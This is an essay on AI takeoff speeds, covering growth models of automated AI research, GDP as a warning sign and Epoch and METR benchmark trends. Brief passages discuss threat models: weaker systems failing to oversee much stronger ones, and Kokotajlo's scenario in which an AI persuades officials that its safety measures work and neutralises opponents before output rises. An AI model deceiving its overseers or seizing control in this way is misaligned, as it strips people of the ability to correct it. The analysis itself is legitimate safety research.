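One objection to the debate is that continuity depends on what people measure and the timescale they use. The step from stone tools to superintelligence would look almost instantaneous on an evolutionary timescale. Even a program that took over the world in a millisecond would show intermediate states if measured finely enough.

The first example is open to this objection. Its growth rate never rises by more than 16 percentage points in a single year. If historians had only one figure every 25 years, they would see growth jump from about 3% to nearly 100% from one figure to the next. Most figures for the ancient economy are centuries apart, so a smooth transition lasting a few decades would look like a jump there too.

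The choice of measure can also hide a jump. Suppose people always buy two goods in fixed proportions and initially spend half their income on each. If AI makes one good ten times cheaper, the cost of the bundle falls from 100 to 55. If AI makes it 10,000 times cheaper, the cost falls to about 50. Output, measured by how many bundles people can buy, rises by 82% in the first case and about 100% in the second, although the technology is a thousand times better in the second case.

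Martin accepts that the distinction is vague, but thinks it is useful for predicting whether existing trends will continue. It can be made more concrete by looking at how AI systems improve. If systems below some level make a few improvements to their successors and then can't find any more, while slightly better systems keep going by themselves, there is a real threshold whatever happens to GDP.

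For someone preparing for AI, the time available to notice a change and respond may matter more than the shape of the curve. Bostrom classifies takeoffs by duration for this reason. He calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Davidson's later model predicts a gradual but very short takeoff. According to Astral Codex Ten, it predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. That would give people plenty of time to notice the change, but not much time to build new institutions.

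I think that makes duration the better basis for most policy, but continuity still matters because some safety methods could work during a short, smooth takeoff and fail during a longer one with a large jump.

### Can weaker systems supervise stronger ones?

Several approaches to AI safety rely on trusted systems to check slightly more capable ones, which then help check the next. Martin argues that this could work even in a very fast takeoff if capability rises in small increments. It would probably fail across a large jump, because the weaker system could not understand what the stronger one was doing.

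*Continuity assumptions* describes a more general version of the problem. If AI crosses a sharp boundary, earlier trends and safety techniques usually stop being reliable. Researchers would then need methods that work the first time, without having tested them on anything similar. The essay also notes that progress could, at least in principle, be continuous in one respect and not in another. For example, AI's economic effects might grow smoothly while its ability to handle unfamiliar problems jumps.

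The steps that matter are those between actual systems, and their size depends partly on developers. If capability on some measure grows tenfold a year, systems built six months apart differ by a factor of about 3.2, and systems built a month apart by about 1.2. A smooth trend can therefore produce large gaps if a company trains one enormous model and skips the intermediate sizes. If people have to study each system before trusting it, even small steps in quick succession could leave them too little time.

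### Could one project pull far ahead?

A sudden threshold would give an advantage to the first project to cross it, but a smooth curve can have the same effect if it is steep enough. Martin calls this a "practical discontinuity," in which one project seems to outsiders to surge ahead without warning.

Suppose two projects follow the same path, six months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it quadruples every year, the leader is twice as capable. At Hanson's doubling time of 2.3 weeks, the leader would be about 2,600 times as capable.

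Under hyperbolic growth, the same lead in time becomes a larger advantage as the singularity approaches, even if neither project's curve has a break. With a scale exponent of one, a project with a six-month lead is only 5% ahead when it is ten years from the singularity. It is ahead by a factor of two when it is six months away, and by a factor of seven when it is one month away.

These figures assume that the rival stays six months behind and gains nothing from the leader. In practice, companies sell access to their systems, employees change jobs and competitors copy successful methods. The gap in months shrinks if copying speeds up along with everything else, but it may not if copying depends on slower work, such as building data centres.

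A break in world growth need not give one project control. Hanson expects a larger rise in the growth rate than Christiano does, but according to *Superintelligence 6*, he has repeatedly criticised the idea that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. He thinks a project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined to get that far ahead, and that most improvements in software would help its rivals too.

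### Would GDP give any warning?

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that world output may accelerate too late to be a useful warning. He focuses on the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. More capable AI would cause both faster economic growth and the point of no return, but the two might require different AI abilities and take different amounts of time to follow.

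Kokotajlo suggests that influencing a government could be easier than automating an economy. Widespread automation requires AI that is cheaper than human workers, but a political faction could rely on one very capable system that costs a million dollars a day to run. The AI might only have to persuade the people in charge that its safety measures worked and that the critics were too cautious. It would not need to take power immediately. Governments might also keep the best systems secret, which would delay their effect on output.

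The delay in putting new technology to use makes the problem worse. Suppose technology in the two-sector examples reaches the economy three years after laboratories develop it. If AI doubles every year, the economy would grow by 5.6% in year 5 while laboratories already had the technology for 19% growth. If AI quadruples every year, the economy would grow by 7% in year 2 while laboratories already had the technology for 142% growth. In Kokotajlo's version of this scenario, growth goes from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%, even though people have watched AI improve for years.

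His historical comparison is European colonialism. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but he dates the clear acceleration in world output to around 1850. The comparison is suggestive, but it depends on what counts as an acceleration. Kremer's population figures already show faster growth between 1400 and 1700, though the rate was under 0.2% a year, too slow to have given people in Mexico or the Philippines much warning of European conquest.

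Kokotajlo also describes the opposite error. A human-level AI might cost $10,000 for each hour of its thinking, making it too expensive to transform the economy, but still be clever enough to neutralise its opponents. Output could later double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, so the takeoff would count as slow even though people had already lost control.

Kokotajlo argues that AI could cause a catastrophe before world growth noticeably rises. Such a rise might require automating something like 30% of human tasks, which could easily include enough to cause a catastrophe. This is his answer to the objection that some acceleration should come first, because AI can be economically useful in far more ways than it can be catastrophic. The 30% is a guess, and he does not claim that the point of no return must come first. His argument works best as a reason not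 to be reassured by ordinary GDP growth. A large acceleration caused by AI would still be a clear sign that something important was happening.

He would rather judge a takeoff by conditions before the point of no return, such as whether smaller failures give people a chance to learn and whether many different projects have advanced AI. These are harder to measure than output. Of the simple numbers, he prefers the market value of leading AI companies. Investors pay for profits they expect later, so this value can rise before the companies' products have much effect on the economy.

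## Would AI that does research restore the old curve or start a new one?

AI could restore the old law of growth without returning the world to the old curve. The law would hold again if economic output could pay for more AI workers, much as it once fed more people. AI that improves its own software is a different case, because that feedback loop can run inside a few companies while the rest of the economy hardly changes. Estimates from 2026 put the software loop close to the boundary between progress that fades out and progress that speeds up.

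### Buying workers instead of feeding them

Davidson wrote his 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know whether economics rules out explosive growth this century. He defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year and concludes that it is plausible but far from certain.

In his simplest example, Google announces robots that can do any job for less than a person costs. Total labour is then people plus robots, and extra output can pay for more robots. This would restore the feedback loop that broke when people stopped having more children as they grew richer.

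In a simplified version of Roodman's model, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by 10% if the workforce grows with output, which is enough to make growth accelerate.

If the number of AI workers adjusted instantly to output, as population does in Kremer's simple model, technology in this example would grow as the 0.1 power of output. Research spending would grow in proportion to output, while the difficulty of research, on modern estimates, would grow as the fourth power of technology, or the 0.4 power of output. Subtracting 0.4 from 1 gives a scale exponent of 0.6. This is close to Roodman's historical estimate of 0.55, but only by luck, since the example's numbers are illustrative.

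Even if AI restored the old exponent, the singularity would come decades after the old curve's date of 2047, because decades of steady growth have left today's growth rate below that curve. But a factory can probably make a robot much faster than parents can raise a worker. That would increase the constant s in the growth law s·y^B, so the growth rate could jump even with the old exponent. Davidson's argument is a good reason to expect the old mechanism to return if AI can do all human work, but it gives little reason to expect the old timing.

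The argument also depends on why growth stopped accelerating. If ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century, adding AI researchers might not restart the acceleration. Davidson checked this with several growth models and found that growth would have kept accelerating despite the difficulty of research if population had kept responding to output. He still thinks uncertainty about the cause is reasonable.

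Someone who sees the industrial revolution as a single step would say that AI doing research would not restore the old curve, because there was no continuing acceleration to restore. Davidson replies that they still need a reason to expect no further steps.

Most experts would probably find this scenario far-fetched. In the most thorough survey Davidson found, all the respondents thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the survey showed them growth rates only for the twentieth century and did not mention advanced AI as a possible cause of faster growth. Davidson adds that 3% growth in 1900 was also far above anything people had seen before.

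### The threshold for acceleration

A smaller loop could run within AI research alone. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce and that workforce builds better AI systems.

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work a given set of chips can do. A version of Jones's rule gives

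growth rate of A = c · E^λ / A^β

where c is a constant and E is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β (beta) measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Suppose that AI does a share f of the research:

E = H^(1−f) · (C·A)^f

Here H is the number of human researchers and C is the quantity of chips running AI researchers. More efficient software gets more work out of the same chips, so AI's effort is C times A. If H and C stay fixed, only A changes, and

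growth rate of A is proportional to A^(fλ − β)

The scale exponent is therefore fλ − β, and growth turns hyperbolic once f exceeds β/λ. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the fully automated case, where f = 1 and the exponent is λ − β.

With λ = 1 and β = 0.7, growth accelerates only if AI does more than 70% of the research. If AI does half, the exponent is −0.2, and each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 13%. If it does 90%, the exponent is +0.2, and each doubling raises the growth rate by 15%.

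Neither efficiency nor its growth rate has to jump at the threshold. Suppose AI's share goes from 60% to 80% overnight, when C·A equals H. Total effort stays the same, so progress continues at the same speed. But each doubling of efficiency now raises the growth rate by about 7%, whereas before the switch it lowered the rate by about 7%. The law of growth has changed, though nobody could see this in the data for some time.

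If AI's effort were already 100 times the human effort, the same overnight switch would multiply total effort by 2.5, and the growth rate would jump too. A gradual rise in f would spread that increase over time.

Growth accelerates slowly just above the threshold. If efficiency is tripling every year when the law changes, the rule for the time remaining, 1/(B × g), gives about 18 years to the singularity with AI doing 75% of the research and three years with AI doing all of it.

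### What the returns to research seem to be

Economists call λ/β the return to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort when progress is steady. The automation threshold is one divided by this return, so if the return is below one, even full automation would not make growth accelerate.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates the return to research by comparing growth rates. It assumes that efficiency tripled each year while the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments also roughly tripled, which gives a return of one. On that estimate, the software loop would have to be fully automated just to sustain a steady rate of growth.

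But the published estimates of efficiency growth that they list run from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Keeping their assumption that research inputs triple each year, the simple formula gives very different thresholds:

| Efficiency gain per year | Return to research | Share AI must do for steady growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | impossible |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | impossible |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 100% |
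| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 88% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 48% |

Some of the estimates cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, and others cover the whole process of building a model. The low figure of 1.5 is for small models, and the same researchers found 2.5 for the largest ones. These differences explain part of the spread, but they don't show which figure belongs in the formula.

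Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score, increases research effort. This avoids estimating f directly. Across past models, multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) added roughly 6.5 points, and they assume that better software has the same effect. If the return to research is one, the loop sustains itself when each point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

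Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per index point. Anthropic's staff reported that its AI made them four times as productive, and the index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise about tenfold over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the actual gain may be even further below the threshold. They also think the gain per point is growing, so an average since early 2025 may understate the latest value.

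This conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of efficiency growth. If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, the required gain falls to about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough.

### Tasks that only people can do

The formula for E favours AI because it assumes that enough AI work can make up for any shortage of people. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones instead modelled production as many tasks that all have to be done. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use a similar model to study AI and growth. In such models, the tasks that AI can't do are weak links that hold back everything else.

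Suppose a research project has ten equally long steps and AI makes nine of them instant. The project is then ten times faster, however good the AI is at those nine steps. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a general formula for this ceiling. With unlimited AI labour, research effort can be at most

(1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the people could do alone. Here f is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ (sigma) measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. A σ of zero means that the tasks have to be done in fixed proportions. Tadepalli uses 0.61.

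| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 35 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 134,000 times |

With fixed proportions, the speed-up stays small until automation is nearly complete. If σ is 0.61, a project that is 90% automated could in principle go hundreds of times faster. A modest difference in how replaceable the human tasks are therefore matters more than the last few percentage points of automation.

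Any value of σ below one removes the 70% threshold. If AI's share stays fixed below 100%, research effort approaches a ceiling while ideas keep getting harder to find, so growth eventually slows. Davidson makes the same point about Aghion and colleagues' model, in which automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily. Lasting acceleration requires the share to keep rising.

Tadepalli works out how fast the ceiling has to rise. In the model, automation is never complete, but the share of tasks left to people shrinks as technology improves. An explosion then requires two returns to each be above one. For each doubling of all research to date, the capability return is the number of times the ceiling doubles, and the efficiency return is the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles.

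Fast progress in capability cannot make up for slow progress in efficiency, because a limited supply of chips limits how much work AI can do. If AI can supply only as much work as the human staff, being able to do more than half the tasks does not raise total effort above twice the human level. Efficiency cannot replace capability either. Tadepalli gives the example that no number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

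Tadepalli uses the growing length of the tasks that AI can finish to estimate a capability return of 3.45 (95% range 0.60 to 8.22). The estimated efficiency return is 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations, and efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80% of them.

The tasks AI can't yet do may be a smaller obstacle than the supply of AI labour. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress explode, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The 49% therefore mostly reflects how little anyone outside the companies knows about efficiency.

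Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed to run experiments and train new models, and computing power could be the tighter limit. A thousand AI researchers with good ideas would still have to wait for chips to test them on. Cunningham and colleagues say that an attempt to measure how far labour can replace experimental computing was inconclusive. They also discuss evidence that many improvements help large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case, progress would stall until companies had bigger computers, however many AI researchers they ran.

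Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power needed to build a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process a thousand times as efficient, the whole job becomes less than twice as efficient. So AI research might pass the test for acceleration for a while and then fail it.

### How fast would it go?

The speed of growth depends on more than whether it accelerates. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* also estimates how much progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research, and how far software is from its ultimate limits. The table uses round numbers to show why the initial speed-up matters. It gives the time for the next thousandfold gain if efficiency was tripling every year before full automation.

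| Scale exponent after automation | No initial speed-up | Fivefold initial speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 (fading) | 21 years | 4.2 years |
| 0 (steady) | 6.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 0.3 (accelerating) | 2.7 years | 0.5 years |

With a fivefold speed-up, even a fading process achieves the thousandfold gain sooner than steady growth at the old rate would. A sudden initial speed-up would also be a rate jump, whatever happened to the exponent afterwards. But duplicated research limits the size of the jump. If λ is 0.5, ten times as much research effort makes progress only 3.2 times as fast.

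Forecasts of this kind share some of their evidence. A paper by Eth and Davidson argued that a software explosion was plausible. Davidson and Houlden note that their own later paper and that one both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates of returns to research. Agreement between the two papers therefore adds little confidence.

Ord questions whether AI growth would be hyperbolic at all. The usual equations assume that every improvement takes effect immediately, but a new AI system has to be designed and trained before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

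Suppose A starts at 1 and each generation adds A². It becomes 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. A grows much faster than exponentially but is still finite after any number of generations. In the corresponding continuous equation, A reaches infinity after one generation.

A true singularity would need infinitely many generations in a finite time. That could happen if each took half as long as the one before, as successive doublings do on a hyperbola with B = 1. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can keep shrinking towards zero, and so expects superexponential growth without a singularity to be the normal case.

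The delay before children became inventors hardly mattered in the old economy, because it lasted perhaps twenty years and output took centuries to double. If AI efficiency triples every year, it doubles in less than eight months, which may be no longer than it takes to develop a new model. A hyperbola fitted to AI progress could therefore stop matching the data much sooner than one fitted to ancient population.

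Ord also points out that the model describes an explosion of labour, in which AI of the same ability does more and more work. AI could make itself more intelligent as well, so the model may understate the effect of full automation.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants that AI may approach human intelligence but doubts that it would then improve itself far beyond our level. He considers the prediction that it would an extraordinary claim that needs equally strong evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad compares such forecasts to the 1960 doomsday formula, which extended a real acceleration far beyond the point where it stopped.

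His main reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find, whoever is looking. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, keeping Moore's law going took an eighteenfold increase in research effort.

The computer chip figures can also support the opposite conclusion. An eighteenfold increase in research effort is about four doublings. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled more than twenty times over the same period. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of the transistor count, a return far above the threshold of one, even though the research got much harder. If the better chips could have done the researchers' work, progress would have accelerated.

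In reply to a similar point, Thorstad argues that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large over many rounds of improvement. The models already include that compounding, since β applies to every round, and growth still accelerates if AI's contribution compounds faster. The stronger version of his objection is that β might not stay constant. Estimates based on a few years of AI progress can't show how hard the next million-fold improvement would be, and some software is already near its limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that uses a chip at 50% efficiency, so its efficiency can at most double.

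Thorstad also argues that physical limits and bottlenecks would stop the process. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new factories and power supplies take time to build. These limits are good reasons to reject infinite growth, which hardly anyone expects, but weaker reasons to reject a temporary acceleration. Software could improve a thousandfold before stopping, which would be enough to cause a large break in the growth rate.

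His last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. If intelligence had risen in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

This is a fair warning against treating efficiency as intelligence, but the scale matters. A fixed gain in a chess rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by a fixed amount, so a straight line on that scale can represent exponential improvement. The Epoch index also rises by a roughly constant number of points each time computing power doubles. The software loop depends on how much research each extra point makes possible, which has to be measured in laboratories.

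Thorstad makes a strong case against confident forecasts of AI vastly more intelligent than people. His case is weaker against the narrower claim that automated research could speed up progress for a few years, because most of his objections get stronger the further growth has to go.

### From AI software to the world economy

Feedback loops that would each fade alone can accelerate together. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips, with λ = 1 and β = 1.2 in each field. If only software improves, the exponent is −0.2 and growth fades. But the supply of AI labour is software efficiency multiplied by chip performance, so it quadruples if both double. The exponent is then 2 − 1.2, or +0.8, so growth accelerates.

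*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for a network of research fields and adds the loop in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The simulation shows how powerful this combination could be, but does not forecast when software research will be fully automated.

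Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates a roughly 50% chance that the software loop would sustain acceleration by itself. The estimates are about 65% for improvements in chip technology and about 80% for the production of more chips. These figures are judgements about what happens after AI research is automated.

Chip production is the closest of the three to the old feedback loop, because output has to pay for factories that make more AI labour. It is probably also the slowest. Trammell and Korinek find that automating all production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research. Automating research would speed up that rise in growth but might not be enough to cause it. This suggests that AI companies could go through a software explosion without restoring the old relationship between world output and its growth rate.

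Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI might improve quickly at programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and much more slowly at messier work. World output could then stay near its usual growth rate while AI software followed a new, much steeper curve. The gap might close suddenly if a narrow system found a way for AI to learn unfamiliar jobs from very few examples.

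Institutions could slow the economic effects even if AI were broadly capable. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. Executives may be poor judges of a technology changing this quickly, but their answers are consistent with adoption taking much longer than invention.

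Forecasts about AI research itself are bolder. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. These forecasts are not directly comparable, because an AI could build its successor without accelerating progress. If the return to research is below one, each successor would take longer to build than the last unless companies kept adding chips.

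## Do measures of AI progress show a smooth acceleration or a change of slope?

AI benchmark scores have risen faster since 2024. A change of slope describes them slightly better than a smooth acceleration, but the records are too short and noisy to rule out either. Evidence from one company also suggests a second speed-up since late 2025, probably caused mostly by AI helping with research. No comparable speed-up has appeared in the wider economy.

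### Telling a bend from a curve

To compare the two explanations, a researcher can fit three formulas to the same series. One is a straight line. Another is two straight lines that meet at a break:

y = a + b·t + d·max(0, t − t₀)

where t₀ is the date of the break and d is how much the slope changes there. The last is a curve that keeps getting steeper, such as y = a + b·t + c·t².

As with Hanson's growth modes, the comparison needs a penalty for extra parameters. Two standard measures are

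AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

where k is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is the probability of the data under the best version of the formula. Lower is better on both. A stricter test is to fit each formula to the early data and see how well it predicts the later data.

These methods can usually detect that a trend has sped up, but not whether it did so suddenly. Suppose a series runs for four years and its slope rises from 8 to 15 points a year exactly halfway through. The best-fitting curve of the kind above stays within 1.3 points of the two lines during those four years, and the typical gap is half a point. One year after the series ends, the two forecasts are 5.6 points apart. New data can therefore show whether the change was sudden, provided nothing else changes in the meantime.

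### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI built its Epoch Capabilities Index because individual benchmarks don't last long enough to show a trend. Weak models fail nearly every question on a hard test, and strong models answer nearly everything on an easy one. The index uses a method from educational testing, in which a model's chance of success depends on the gap between its ability and the difficulty of the test:

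chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, Epoch can estimate all these numbers together and put old and new models on one scale. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

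Epoch AI's first test for a break covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a new record. The best-fitting break was on 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The AIC was 48.8 for one line and 43.6 for two, which makes the broken line 13.5 times better supported. But with only 17 data points, statisticians often use a correction that penalises extra parameters more heavily, which would reduce that figure to about 4.

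The date of the break is also uncertain, with a 90% range from March 2023 to August 2024. The analysis compared a two-line fit with a single line, but not with a smooth curve. The scores are too imprecise to establish a difference of about a point. Epoch's range for Gemini 3 Pro, one of the record holders, ran from 151.5 to 158.4.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight formulas, including a hyperbola, to four measures of AI progress, and judged them mainly by how well they forecast the next six months. Three of the measures had clearly sped up: the index, METR's time horizons and a combined score for mathematics. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, described those three best. Reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024, work through a problem at length before answering, and companies train them heavily by trial and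 error on problems with checkable answers.

Several smoothly accelerating formulas forecast some of the measures almost as well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, which is based on unusual machine-learning problems. This measure allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, which may be why the new training improved scores less. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break could easily go unnoticed.

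The two lines show a jump in both level and rate. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI estimates progress at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. When the first reasoning models came out, their line was already about 4.7 points above the old one, equal to roughly nine months of progress at the old rate. That would be a tiny jump by the standards of AI Impacts, which counted only jumps equal to more than ten years of progress, though ten years is a very long time in this field.

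The 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026 lie within about two points of a straight line. This favours a single change of slope, because a curve that kept getting steeper should have diverged from the line by then.

Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June, and no public model had beaten it by the beginning of September, when it was nearly three points below the line. This is only weak evidence of a slowdown, because the record OpenAI's o1 set in December 2024 also stood for more than three months.

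Epoch's line projects a score of about 170 for the end of 2026, with a 90% range of roughly 166 to 176, so only an exceptionally high score would be clear evidence of a departure from the trend. Even that score could reflect a one-time jump, the start of a steeper line or part of a curve, and researchers could tell these apart only by how much the next few models added.

### METR's time horizons

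METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, measures progress in human working time, which is easier to interpret. It collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in expert time, that it would be expected to complete in half of its attempts. METR (2026) estimated this at 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

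The growth rate depends on the starting date and the set of tasks. In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

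METR never ran the new tasks on models from before 2023, so the top row combines old results with new ones.

Doubling times get shorter down both columns, as they would on a hyperbola. They would also get shorter if growth had switched once, around 2024, from a slower exponential rate to a faster one, because later starting dates leave out more of the slow period. In March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, but most of the models from the faster period came out after that. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still cited that comparison in 2026.

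Changing the tasks affected the estimates almost as much as some of the changes over time did. METR's new collection of tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

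The estimates also depend increasingly on statistical choices. METR (2026) later corrected a mistake that had inflated recent horizons, lowering some by up to 20%. That is about a third of a doubling, which moves a model by about a month along the trend. A shift of that size matters little over six years but quite a lot when looking for a change over six months.

The larger problem is that the tasks have become too easy for the models. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and the horizon had reached roughly 17 hours by April 2026, according to an explainer by Globaia. The time horizons therefore provide evidence of a speed-up around 2024 but almost none about progress after the spring of 2026.

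### How the scale can make or hide a break

Steady improvement can look like acceleration if equal gains in ability produce increasingly large gains in the score. Suppose a model's ability rises by one unit a year on the educational-testing scale. On a test of suitable difficulty, with the slope parameter a equal to 1, its success rate would go from 12% to 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% in successive years. Progress would seem to speed up and then slow down, even though ability rose at a constant rate.

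As with chess ratings, a straight line on the Epoch index means exponential growth in the odds of success. It may also mean exponential growth in effective computing power, which is computing power adjusted for better methods. Cunningham and colleagues' figure is 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in computing power. If better methods count the same as extra compute, 6 points a year corresponds to 2.5-fold annual growth in effective computing power, and 14 points to 8.6-fold. Even a straight line on the index therefore means very fast growth in effective computing power, the quantity that most growth models use.

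Changes in the tests can also create a bend. Overlap between benchmarks prevents this only if they all measure much the same ability. If AI has improved fastest at programming and mathematics, and the newer benchmarks mostly test those subjects, the index will accelerate even if progress in other abilities has not. Epoch similarly warns that its three accelerating measures are concentrated in these two fields. Those measures test many of the same models on similar kinds of work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

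METR's unit, an hour of human work, seems more solid, but the definition of a horizon can still change the shape of its growth. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses an alternative definition, the task length at which an AI does as well as a person, who also fails more often on longer tasks.

Suppose the AI is better at one-minute tasks, but its log-odds of success fall faster as tasks get longer. If its starting advantage is A, and the two rates of decline are r for the AI and h for the person, the horizon L satisfies

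ln L = A / (r − h)

If A is 2 and h is 0.3, lowering r from 0.6 to 0.5 raises the horizon from 13 hours to 15 days, and lowering r to 0.4 raises it to more than 900 years. At an r of 0.3 the horizon is infinite, because the AI stays ahead at every length. Slight yearly gains in reliability would therefore produce a finite-time singularity in the horizon, without anything extraordinary happening on the day it arrived.

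A jump in level is the hardest kind of break to create or hide by changing the scale, because it remains a jump on any continuous scale that keeps the scores in the same order. A sudden change of slope also stays sudden under smooth rescaling, but a gradual acceleration may disappear, since exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic axis. New records arrive months apart, however, so a sudden change of slope and a gradual one can look identical.

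Of the three kinds of break, a change of law is the one whose detection depends most on the scale of measurement, because the law relates a quantity's growth rate to its size. The Epoch index can show level jumps and large rate jumps, but its scale has no natural zero, so a percentage growth rate in points would be meaningless. It can show a change of law only with an extra assumption, such as the one about effective computing power. Time horizons could show all three kinds of break directly if METR had enough long tasks to keep measuring the horizons.

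### Did AI cause the speed-up?

The break in 2024 probably did not come from AI speeding up research. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Matheus Popst points out that the break happened at least 18 months before AI was much help to researchers. Popst suggests instead that companies were rapidly expanding new methods from a very low base, which would make the acceleration temporary.

If trial-and-error training starts at 1% of a company's computing budget and grows tenfold a year while the whole budget triples, it takes up 11% of the budget after two years and 37% after three. It would need more than the entire budget after four, so its growth has to slow to the budget's pace before then. The faster slope in AI progress could end when that happens.

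The evidence for a second speed-up comes from Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, which METR spent 11 weeks examining in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on its version of the Epoch index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

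METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though it was very unsure of that figure. If the figure is right, progress without the extra help from AI would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR's overall range for the speed-up was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, partly because the earlier period may have been unusually slow and the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

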